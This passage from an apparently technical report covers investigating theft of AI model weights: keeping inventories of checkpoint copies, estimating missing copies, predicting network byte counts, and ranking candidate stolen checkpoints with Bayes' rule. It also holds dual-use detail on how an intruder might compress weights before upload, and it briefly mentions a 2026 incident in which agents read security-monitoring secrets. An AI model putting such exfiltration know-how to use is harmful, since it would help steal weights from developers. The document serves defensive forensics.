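| Location | Cloud account, region, bucket and path | Finding read records and naming the copy |
| Key holder | Evaluation team's key in the key management system | Checking who could decrypt the files |
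| Creation and deletion | Written March 2, 14:05 UTC; deleted March 9, 02:00 UTC | Comparing existence windows with the transfer |

The parent field matters most when a hash matches several checkpoints. If a fragment comes from a layer that the developer froze during tuning, investigators can follow the parent links to find every model that contains that layer. The entry for a quantized copy should name the original checkpoint as its parent and give the exact steps used to quantize it, including any sample text the software used.

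Knowing who holds the encryption key helps when an intruder takes encrypted files. The files are useless without the key, so investigators should check whether the key management system also decrypted anything for the intruder. If two teams encrypt the same checkpoint with different keys, the stored files will have different hashes, so the developer should record hashes of the unencrypted content.

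For a copy in a server's memory, the location is a machine or group of machines, and the dates are when the server loaded and dropped the weights. A copy in a storage system that keeps deleted files needs two end dates, one for when an engineer deleted it and one for when the system permanently removed it.

This inventory differs from the model registries in some governance proposals. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends recording a model's developer, parameter count, training compute and data, architecture, and security standards. An investigator could use the parameter count and architecture to estimate a checkpoint's size. But this information describes the model as a whole, so it would be the same for a copy in a training bucket and a copy at a customer's site.

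Developers must keep inventory entries for deleted copies, because they may not discover a theft until months later. If the inventory lists only existing copies, the stolen checkpoint may no longer be on it when the investigation starts. Its size and hashes may also be impossible to recover once the files are gone.

Keeping old entries takes little storage if the developer stores each checkpoint's details once and points to them from each copy's entry. ByteDance did roughly 35,000 reshardings in six months. If each one had left a new copy, and each entry took up 1 kB, a year of entries at that rate would fill only 70 MB.

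### What RAND and the EU Code call for

RAND's report defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The measures for each level are benchmarks that a developer may adapt. They come mainly from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, so they reflect informed judgement rather than tests of what prevents theft.

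At RAND's first security level, the developer logs which account accessed the weights and when. At the second, it keeps weights only on servers, not laptops. RAND calls gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control".

RAND accepts that untracked copies may still exist at the second level, for example if a researcher has copied the weights to a separate server. The developer must either prevent copies that break the security rules or regularly search its network for them.

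The third level is much stricter. The developer stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, and each time someone wants to copy the full weights, they need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, and only 20 people may be able to make them. These approvals would give the developer much of its inventory, since each one shows who wanted a copy and why.

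Fewer copies mean fewer places to check after a theft, but the restrictions also make some work on models harder. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which its third level forbids outside an isolated network. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed about how many people should have access at higher levels, and some thought a drastic reduction was unnecessary or impractical.

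*Securing AI Model Weights* is advice, whereas the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* binds its signatories to the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". The measure for achieving it, listed in Appendix 4.2 under "Protection of unreleased model parameters", is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

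The registry requirement probably covers models that customers can use only through an API. The heading refers to unreleased *parameters*, and the Code's security commitment lasts until a developer either publishes the parameters for download or securely deletes them. The glossary does not define "unreleased", so this reading is not certain. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the registry as a requirement for "unreleased models", which could mislead developers into thinking that a model already on sale is exempt.

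The requirement has three other limits:

- It applies only to models with systemic risk, which concern what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers".
- A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.
- A signatory may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective, but has to justify the change in its report on the model.

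A registry could comply with the Code and still be of little use for matching. The Code calls for devices and locations but does not mention checkpoints, representations, sizes or hashes. Investigators reading the entry "evaluation cluster 3: model parameters" would know where to look but not what the intruder could have taken. Appendix 4.2 also does not specify how long to keep entries for deleted copies, and it is unclear whether weights in a running server's memory count as "stored".

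### What developers say they do

Anthropic has published more about this than most developers. In 2025, its basic security standard required strict protocols "to regulate weight copies on company networks" and allowed storage only on approved, restricted systems. Its stricter standard also required minimizing and monitoring access to the weights.

When Anthropic announced its 2025 safeguards, it explained that it also requires two people to authorize access to weights and limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. Both controls depend on knowing where the weights are. If a researcher had moved a copy to an ordinary server, the bandwidth limit around the secure environment would not slow a thief who took the copy from that server.

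In 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production service come from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal that a server is running a different checkpoint from the one listed in the inventory. It could not find a copy that nobody is using, such as one in a backup or on an old research machine.

These are the company's own descriptions, and they don't show how complete its records are. No leading developer appears to have published how many copies it holds or the results of a search for unlisted ones.

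### Stale entries, short-lived copies and thieves

An inventory kept in a spreadsheet that engineers update by hand will soon be out of date. A better method is for the software that writes, copies or deletes checkpoints to update the inventory at the same time. If the entry can't be recorded, the copy fails.

Some people will still copy files by other means, so the developer also needs regular scans. But scans alone miss most short-lived copies. A weekly snapshot of the developer's storage has about a one in 28 chance of catching a copy that exists for six hours. A copy that appears in a scan but not in the inventory should trigger an alert, because someone bypassed the usual software to make it.

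The list stays manageable even when there are many copies. A reinforcement-learning run that updates 20 groups of servers every ten minutes creates 2,880 in-memory copies a day. At 1 kB per entry, listing them all would take about 1 GB a year. The developer can reduce this by keeping one entry per group, with a log of which versions the group loaded and when. For serving machines that all load the same checkpoint, the developer can list the group and record when each machine joined or left.

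The more serious worry is that the list would help thieves. An intruder who read it could choose the least protected copy and would know which checkpoints had no safety tuning. Anthropic redacted the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's protections. All full-time employees can see the full version, but an inventory of copies should have far fewer readers.

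A developer can limit the danger by keeping the inventory in a separate system with its own administrators. The software that makes copies should be able to add entries but not read or change existing ones. The July 2026 incident showed why separate credentials matter, since the secrets the agents read included some for OpenAI's own security monitoring.

The developer can also set a trap in the inventory. RAND recommends honeypots, decoys that look valuable to an intruder, from its third level upwards. One inventory entry could point to a bucket of worthless files that no employee has a reason to open, and anyone who read from that bucket would reveal that they had seen the list.

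Leaving copies off a list does little to hide them from a skilled intruder, because someone with administrator rights can search storage for very large files just as the developer can. Without a list, the intruder may know more about the copies than the investigators do.

### Rebuilding a list after a breach

If the inventory is missing or unreliable, investigators first have to stop automatic deletion. Otherwise, a training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours and permanently keeps one a day will delete the other five. Keeping those five, at 5.68 TB each, takes about 28 TB of extra storage a day. If that is impossible, engineers should at least record each checkpoint's sizes, hashes and dates before deleting it. They also need to keep logs longer, because many systems delete them after a few weeks or months.

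Investigators can then combine several sources, each with different gaps:

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Storage scans | Copies that exist now, including unauthorized ones | Deleted copies, memory, and machines outside the scan |
| Job logs | Files that scheduled jobs read and wrote, including deleted ones | Copies that someone made by hand |
| Deployment records | Which version each server ran, and when | Copies that nobody served |
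| Read logs of known copies | Machines that received the weights | Reads of copies that are not yet on the list |
| Storage bills | Sudden changes in the amount of stored data | What the data was |

Storage scans should cover every cloud account, local disk, image store and backup. Hashing all that data would be slow, since one machine would need 86 days to process 10 petabytes at the 1,350 MB per second that Wang and colleagues measured for tensor hashing.

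Starting with file headers is much faster. If the 10 petabytes were in files of 5 GB, there would be 2 million of them, and a scanner that read 500 headers a second would finish in a little over an hour. Safetensors headers give the tensor shapes, and GGUF files begin with the letters "GGUF". Investigators then need to hash only the files that could hold one of the developer's models. They have to treat encrypted files and archives separately, because these hide the headers.

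Job logs are the best source of information about deleted copies. A conversion job normally records its input, output and settings, so investigators may be able to work out the size and layout of files that no longer exist. Storage bills can confirm the dates. If a bucket shrank by 812 GB on March 9, someone probably deleted a 16-bit copy of a 405-billion-parameter model that day. The cloud provider keeps its own billing records, which an intruder in the developer's account can't normally alter.

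Investigators can use the read logs of known copies to find others. Every complete read sent the weights somewhere, such as a server's memory, another bucket or a researcher's disk. Investigators check each destination, add any copy they find to the list, and then examine that copy's reads. They continue until they have accounted for every complete read or run out of logs.

Investigators should also ask people what copies they have made. Researchers often remember copies they made for a quick experiment, but may not admit to them if they expect punishment. RAND recommends making it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device, and the same approach makes sense for reporting an unauthorized copy.

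Each entry in the rebuilt list should show where the information came from and how certain it is. A file that investigators have hashed is much better evidence than a line in a job log, since the job may have failed before it finished writing the file.

### Estimating how many copies are still missing

Investigators can estimate how many copies are missing by comparing two searches. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many of the marked fish turn up in the next.

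Suppose a storage scan finds 80 copies and a search of job and deployment records finds 60, with 50 copies in both. To keep the comparison fair, investigators count only copies that still exist. The second search found 50 of the 80 copies from the first, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all the copies, the total is 60 ÷ 0.625 = 96. The general formula is:

estimated total = first search × second search ÷ copies in both = 80 × 60 ÷ 50 = 96

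Together the searches found 80 + 60 − 50 = 90 different copies, so about six are missing. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, with a 95% range from no missing copies to about 12.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a copy found in the first search is no more likely than any other copy to be found in the second. In practice, they rarely are, because both searches are likely to find a copy in a well-managed bucket and miss one that a researcher made by hand on a forgotten server. If another 40 copies were on machines that neither search could reach, the searches would still find 80 and 60 copies, with 50 in common. The estimate would still be 96, but the true total would be about 136.

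Splitting the results by environment can reveal part of the problem:

| Environment | First search | Second search | In both | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and serving | 60 | 48 | 45 | 63 | 64 |
| Research and evaluation | 20 | 12 | 5 | 27 | 48 |
| **Sum** | **80** | **60** | **50** | **90** | **112** |

Based on the same 90 copies, the estimate is now 22 missing copies, 21 of them in research and evaluation. The estimate of 48 is very rough because it depends on only five shared copies, but investigators can use it to decide where to search next.

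Inconsistent names cause the opposite error. If the scan lists a copy by its bucket and the job logs list it by a local path, investigators may count it twice. Ten such mistakes would reduce the overlap from 50 to 40, raising the number of apparent copies to 100 and the estimated total to 120. Investigators should therefore match entries by hash and physical location before calculating anything.

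A developer can test its searches more directly by hiding dummy checkpoints before any breach. If a search finds 16 of 20 dummies, it probably misses about a fifth of the real copies in similar places. Someone outside the search team should choose the hiding places, which should include old research machines and partners' systems as well as the main storage.

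## From counted bytes to a ranked list of candidates

Once investigators have a list of copies, they can predict how many bytes each one would add to the network records. This is rarely the same as the file size, because an intruder may compress the files and because network equipment often counts more than their content:

counted bytes = file bytes × compression ratio × (1 + header share) + retransmissions + unrelated traffic

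The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so it is 1 for uncompressed files. The header share is the number of bytes the network adds for each byte of content.

### What the network adds

Computers send a large file as a series of packets, which on most internet connections hold up to 1,500 bytes each. The IP header, which contains the addresses, takes up 20 bytes. The TCP header, which keeps the packets in order, takes up another 20, and timestamps usually add 12, leaving 1,448 bytes for content.

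TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, adds a little more. It divides the data into records, and a standard published by the RFC Editor gives their maximum size as 2^14, or 16,384, bytes of data. In the current version, each record has 22 extra bytes: a 5-byte header, one byte for the type of content, and a 16-byte tag that reveals tampering. For full packets and full records:

(1,500 ÷ 1,448) × (16,406 ÷ 16,384) = 1.0373

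The header share is therefore about 3.7%, but it varies with the network's settings. The last column shows the effect on a file transfer of 820.2 GB, the size of the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B with duplicate key-value heads.

| Type of packet | Content per packet | Header share | Counted bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 bytes, IPv4, timestamps | 1,448 bytes | 3.7% | 850.8 GB |
| 1,500 bytes, IPv4, no timestamps | 1,460 bytes | 2.9% | 843.8 GB |
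| 1,500 bytes, IPv6, timestamps | 1,428 bytes | 5.2% | 862.7 GB |
| 9,000 bytes, IPv4, timestamps | 8,948 bytes | 0.7% | 826.0 GB |

Networks inside data centres often use 9,000-byte packets, so the same files can produce a smaller byte count there than at the company's internet connection.

Whether a record includes headers depends on the equipment. Many routers and firewalls export their totals in the standard IPFIX format. IANA's *IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Entities*, the official list of the format's fields, defines the usual byte count as including IP headers and everything after them. Counters on network switches normally also include the Ethernet framing, which adds 18 bytes per packet and raises the share to 5.0%. Storage logs usually count only the content.

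IPFIX records can also include the number of packets, so investigators can calculate the total size of the headers instead of assuming a percentage. Suppose a record shows 850 GB in 566.7 million packets. At 52 bytes per packet, the IP and TCP headers total 29.5 GB. Subtracting them and the TLS overhead leaves 819.4 GB of content. If the equipment counted only one packet in 1,000 and multiplied the result by 1,000, random error would normally change the total by less than 0.3%.

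Retransmissions are harder to correct for. The router counts a resent packet twice if the first copy was lost after passing through it, but only once if the first copy never reached it. Investigators can estimate the effect by sending a file of known size over the same route and comparing the recorded byte count with the file's size. They can estimate unrelated traffic from records of ordinary days.

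### Encryption and size

Encryption replaces each byte with another that looks random, so the encrypted data is about as long as the original. The IETF (2024) warns in a draft of the current TLS standard that TLS doesn't hide the length of the data. The software at either end can add padding to disguise the length, but this is optional.

Padding, VPNs and Base64 encoding only make a transfer larger. A VPN wraps each packet in another set of headers. Base64 writes binary data as ordinary text, which an intruder may need in order to send files through a web form or a chat service. It stores six bits in each 8-bit character, so the encoded data is 133% of its original size.

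An intruder who wants to compress the files has to do it before encrypting them, because encrypted data has no patterns left for compression software to use.

### How far lossless compression can go

Lossless compression makes a file smaller without changing any weight. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, the sign bit and the seven fraction bits are close to random, but a few values of the 8-bit exponent are far more common than the rest. In the language models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights. Good compression software can store these exponents in an average of about 2.6 bits instead of eight:

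1 + 2.6 + 7 = 10.6 bits, or 66% of 16

This limit seems to apply to most trained models. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 contain 10.46 bits of information each, about 65% of the 16 bits each one occupies. Investigators should therefore doubt any explanation that requires ordinary BF16 weights to shrink to half their size.

The same arithmetic explains the ratios for other formats. Compression saves roughly 5.4 exponent bits per weight, which is a third of a 16-bit weight but only a sixth of a 32-bit one. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has five exponent bits, so compression saves less.

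Tests on real models closely match these estimates. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 405B to 67.2% of its original size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a compressed format that graphics processors can read directly, which reduced the same model from 811.7 to 551.2 GB, or 67.9%. The 15 models in that study shrank to between 68% and 72% of their original size. The method compresses only certain layers, which probably explains why models with large embedding tables shrank less. In *NeuralZip* (2026), Bravo, Horváth and colleagues found that exponents shrank to about a third of their size in newer models such as Qwen 3.5 2B, which again reduces the whole model to about two-thirds.

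*To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models with 8-bit floating-point weights. Based on the file sizes it lists, five language models shrank to between 85% and 87% of their original size, though the percentages printed beside those sizes go up to 90%. Heilper and Singer mention a range of 55% to 70% for the same format, but their only result for a complete model is 83%.

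| Format | Size after compression | Models tested | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 66–67% | Falcon 7B, BLOOM, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
| 32-bit | 83% | BERT, OLMo, Wav2Vec | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
| 32-bit, rounded after training | 34–48% | T5, XLM-RoBERTa, CLIP | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
| FP16 | 84–85% | A Mistral variant, Stable Video Diffusion | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
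| FP16, probably converted from BF16 | 67% | Llama 2 13B, Tulu 7B | Hershcovitch and colleagues |
| FP8 | 83% | Llama 3 70B | Heilper and Singer |
| FP8 | 85–87% | DeepSeek-R1-0528, Llama 3.3 70B and three Qwen3 models | Yang and colleagues |
| NVFP4 | 95% | DeepSeek-R1 | Heilper and Singer |

The NVFP4 copy shrank only because its scales compressed, since the 4-bit values looked random. Hershcovitch and colleagues also found that some GGUF files didn't compress at all, while some models in the GPTQ and AWQ quantized formats shrank to between 85% and 91% of their original size.

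The compressed size of training state is less predictable. When the same researchers tuned a BF16 version of RoBERTa, a small language model, its optimizer state compressed to 54% of its original size, mainly because the part for the embedding table compressed well. This is weak evidence of how well the 32-bit optimizer moments of a large model would compress.

How much the weights shrink also depends on the compression software. Zstd, a common general-purpose program, reduced Llama 3.1 weights only to 77.7% of their original size, and the faster LZ4 and Snappy saved nothing. An intruder who already has a public base model can send just the compressed differences between it and a tuned version. Wang and colleagues reduced many tuned models by more than half this way.

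An intruder could save time by compressing the weights before uploading them. Hershcovitch and colleagues' program compressed 1.15 GB of BF16 weights per second on a single laptop core, so 1,220 GB would take about 18 minutes. At an upload speed of 25 MB per second, reducing the data to two-thirds of its original size would shorten the upload by about four and a half hours.

### Three explanations for 850 GB

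Suppose a firewall summary shows that 850 GB went to an unknown address over one night, but doesn't specify whether this includes headers. The inventory contains three possible explanations:

- the 16-bit weights of a 405-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, in the version with duplicate key-value heads
- the training state of a 70.55-billion-parameter model, at 12 bytes per parameter
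- the 16-bit weights of a 610-billion-parameter model, compressed to 67%.

| Candidate | Size on disk | Content sent | With 3.7% headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405B weights | 820.2 GB | 820.2 GB | 850.8 GB |
| 70B training state | 846.6 GB | 846.6 GB | 878.2 GB |
| 610B weights, compressed | 1,220 GB | 817.4 GB | 847.9 GB |

If the firewall counts headers, the first and third candidates fit to within 0.3%, and the training state is 28 GB too large. If it counts only content, the training state fits to within 0.4%, and the other two are more than 3% too small. Investigators should therefore first find out what the firewall counts. The manufacturer's documentation or a test transfer should show this.

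The prediction for the 405B weights is close to the record but 0.8 GB above it. A lost firewall report or a slightly lower header share could explain the difference, but retransmissions can't, because they would make the record larger. If the inventory also included the version without duplicate heads, its prediction would be 842.0 GB. Retransmissions and unrelated traffic could easily account for the remaining 8 GB, so that version would be a fourth candidate.

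The compressed candidate needs more assumptions than the others. It requires that the intruder read all 1,220 GB and then compressed it with software designed for model weights, since Zstd would have left about 948 GB of content. If the storage log records that the intruder's account read only 820 GB that night, this candidate becomes very unlikely.

### Updating the odds

Investigators can combine different kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is:

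odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a given candidate was the source. The likelihood ratio is one candidate's likelihood divided by another's. Evidence that is equally probable under both candidates has a ratio of 1 and doesn't favor either, even if it fits both well.

Suppose investigators initially give the 405B weights a probability of 50% and the 70B training state 20%, so the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favor of the 405B weights. They then find that the intruder uploaded 191 separate files. The publishing tool split the 405B weights into 191 files, but the intruder might have packed them into an archive, so the investigators put the probability of seeing 191 separate files at 0.5 if the 405B weights were the source. They put it at 0.01 if the source was the training state, which 512 workers wrote. The likelihood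 ratio is 50, which raises the odds to 125 to 1.

With more than two candidates, investigators multiply each one's starting probability by its likelihood, then divide each result by the total so that the final probabilities add up to 100%. The list must include the possibility that the stolen checkpoint is not in the inventory. Here that possibility starts at 20%, about what investigators might choose if their searches had missed a fifth of hidden dummy checkpoints. The compressed 610B weights start at 10% because they need the most assumptions.

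| | 405B weights | 70B training state | 610B weights, compressed | Not in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting probability** | **50%** | **20%** | **10%** | **20%** |
| Likelihood of 191 uploads | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **After the file count** | **91.6%** | **0.7%** | **0.4%** | **7.3%** |
| Likelihood of the dates | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **After the dates** | **91.9%** | **0.7%** | **under 0.1%** | **7.4%** |
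| Likelihood of the hash match | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **After the hash match** | **99.9%** | **under 0.1%** | **under 0.1%** | **0.1%** |

All the likelihoods are illustrative. The second piece of evidence is that the developer finished writing the 610B checkpoint two hours after the transfer began. Its likelihood under the 610B candidate is 0.01 rather than zero because one of the timestamps may be wrong. Investigators should avoid zero, since no later evidence could then bring the candidate back. The third piece is that the hash of a shard from a staging machine matches the manifest of the 405B weights.

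The dates don't count against an unlisted checkpoint because nobody knows when it existed. Until investigators find the hash, most of the evidence helps only to distinguish the listed candidates from each other. Even if that evidence eliminated the other two listed candidates, the probability that the 405B weights were copied would rise to only 92.6%, with the remaining 7.4% assigned to an unlisted checkpoint.

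The 0.1 in the last column is the most doubtful likelihood. An unlisted tuning run of the same 405B model would be as likely to produce 191 files as the listed checkpoint. If half of all unlisted checkpoints were such runs, the likelihood would be at least 0.25, and the listed checkpoint's probability after accounting for the dates would fall from 92% to 83%. If investigators also doubled the starting probability of an unlisted source to 40%, the listed checkpoint's probability would fall to 65%.

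The hash match makes these choices much less important. Under both pessimistic assumptions, the listed checkpoint still has a probability of 99.4%. This result depends on the recovered shard being unique to that checkpoint. If the shard contained only frozen layers, the likelihood for an unlisted source might be 0.5, and the final probability would be 96% under the original assumptions and 77% under the pessimistic ones.

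The first column also assumes that the developer made this version of only one checkpoint. If it had made the same version of seven equally plausible checkpoints, each would have a probability of about 13% once the dates are taken into account. Their combined probability would still favour the 405B weights, but investigators couldn't tell which checkpoint the intruder had taken.

A developer can replace some of these guesses with measurements. For example, it could move 100 known checkpoints with common download and archive tools, then record how often its logs still show the correct file count. The developer should write down the starting probabilities before investigators see the file count or the hashes, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the answer.

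### Partial and repeated transfers

A partial copy of a larger checkpoint can have the same byte count as a full copy of a smaller one. The 405B model's training state, at 12 bytes per parameter, is 4.87 TB, so an intruder who lost access after copying 17% of it would also have sent about 819 GB. Investigators should look for signs of an interruption, such as an incomplete last file or a failed request in the storage log.

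Repeated transfers cause the opposite problem. Six downloads of a 70B model's 16-bit weights add up to the size of its training state at 12 bytes per parameter. Two downloads of the 405B model's 8-bit copy come to 812 GB, almost exactly the size of one 16-bit copy. Connection start and end times can reveal the repetition, and so can file names in the storage log.

The network records can also introduce errors. IPFIX byte counts cover only the period since the previous report, so investigators have to add up many reports for a transfer that lasts all night. If one report is missing, a complete transfer looks partial. If the data passed through two routers and investigators add both sets of reports, they count the same transfer twice.

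### Evidence counted twice

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the firewall and the cloud provider both recorded 191 uploads. The second record confirms the count but doesn't further narrow down which checkpoint has 191 files. If investigators multiplied by the file-count likelihoods twice, the probability they assign to the 405B weights after accounting for the dates would wrongly rise from 92% to 98%.

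Evidence can also overlap in less obvious ways. A list of file sizes already contains the file count and the total size, so investigators should use one likelihood for the whole list. Several shards recovered from the same folder on a staging machine are also closely related evidence, since one intruder probably put them all there, but having several helps rule out a coincidence involving a single frozen layer.

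To check whether two pieces of evidence overlap, investigators can estimate how likely the second piece would be, given the first, if a particular candidate was the one copied. If that probability is nearly the same for every candidate, the second piece should hardly change the odds.

### Sums of several files

An intruder may take more than one checkpoint, but checking combinations of checkpoints makes an accidental match much more likely. Twenty candidates can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A company that hosts other developers' models might store Kimi K2.5 (595.0 GB) and an NVFP4 copy of Llama 3.1 405B (228.3 GB), which total 823.3 GB, within 0.5% of the 819.4 GB in the example.

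If the sizes of the 20 candidates were spread evenly between 100 GB and 2 TB, the average number of accidental matches within 1% of 819.4 GB would be:

| Combination | Number of combinations | Average accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 20 | 0.17 |
| Two candidates | 190 | 0.53 |
| Three candidates | 1,140 | 0.37 |

A matching pair would therefore turn up by chance in roughly two investigations out of five. Investigators can allow for this by dividing one starting probability among all the pairs. If they assign a 10% probability to a theft of two checkpoints, each of the 190 pairs starts at about 0.05%. They then need strong evidence for a specific pair, such as two groups of connections to different storage buckets.

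Different assumptions about headers and compression multiply the options in the same way. Twenty single candidates, four possible header shares and three compression ratios give 240 predicted sizes. Before comparing sizes, investigators should determine the header share from the equipment and choose a tolerance, such as 1%. They should also look for traces of compression software before allowing for compression.

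### Wording the conclusion

A percentage can make a rough judgement look like a measurement. Investigators should therefore report a range, list the assumptions behind it, and use a small set of phrases with fixed meanings, such as those in the scale below. The percentages in the scale are probabilities under the most pessimistic reasonable assumptions, including those about unlisted checkpoints.

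| Wording | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The size and dates fit, though other candidates may fit equally well |
| "Probably" | At least two independent kinds of trace support the candidate, and its probability is above 50% |
| "Very likely" | The same, with a probability above 90% |
| "Identified" | A recovered file or a record of individual reads points to this candidate alone, and its probability is above 99% |
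| "Ruled out" | Reliable evidence contradicts the candidate, even allowing for errors in the records and for partial or repeated transfers |

"Consistent with" is easy to misread as "probably". A report that uses the phrase should name the other candidates that fit, because an executive or regulator who reads that the traffic was "consistent with the 405B model" will otherwise assume that investigators have identified the stolen model.

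In the 850 GB example, the total alone fits three candidates. Adding the file count and dates makes the 405B weights the probable source, with a probability between 65% and 92%. Only the higher figure would justify "very likely". The hash match on a unique shard raises the lower figure to 99.4%, which is high enough to call the source "identified".

Investigators may need to word their findings about the model family, representation, checkpoint and copy differently. After the hash match, they might write: "We identified the checkpoint as tuned checkpoint 12, in 16-bit form without training state. The intruder probably read the evaluation team's copy, but we have not ruled out an unlisted one." The finding about the copy needs its own evidence, such as an unexplained read in the storage log.

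This wording also suits the reporting schedule in the EU Code. The initial report may only be able to list the models consistent with the traffic. Later updates can narrow the list and explain which new evidence changed the conclusion.
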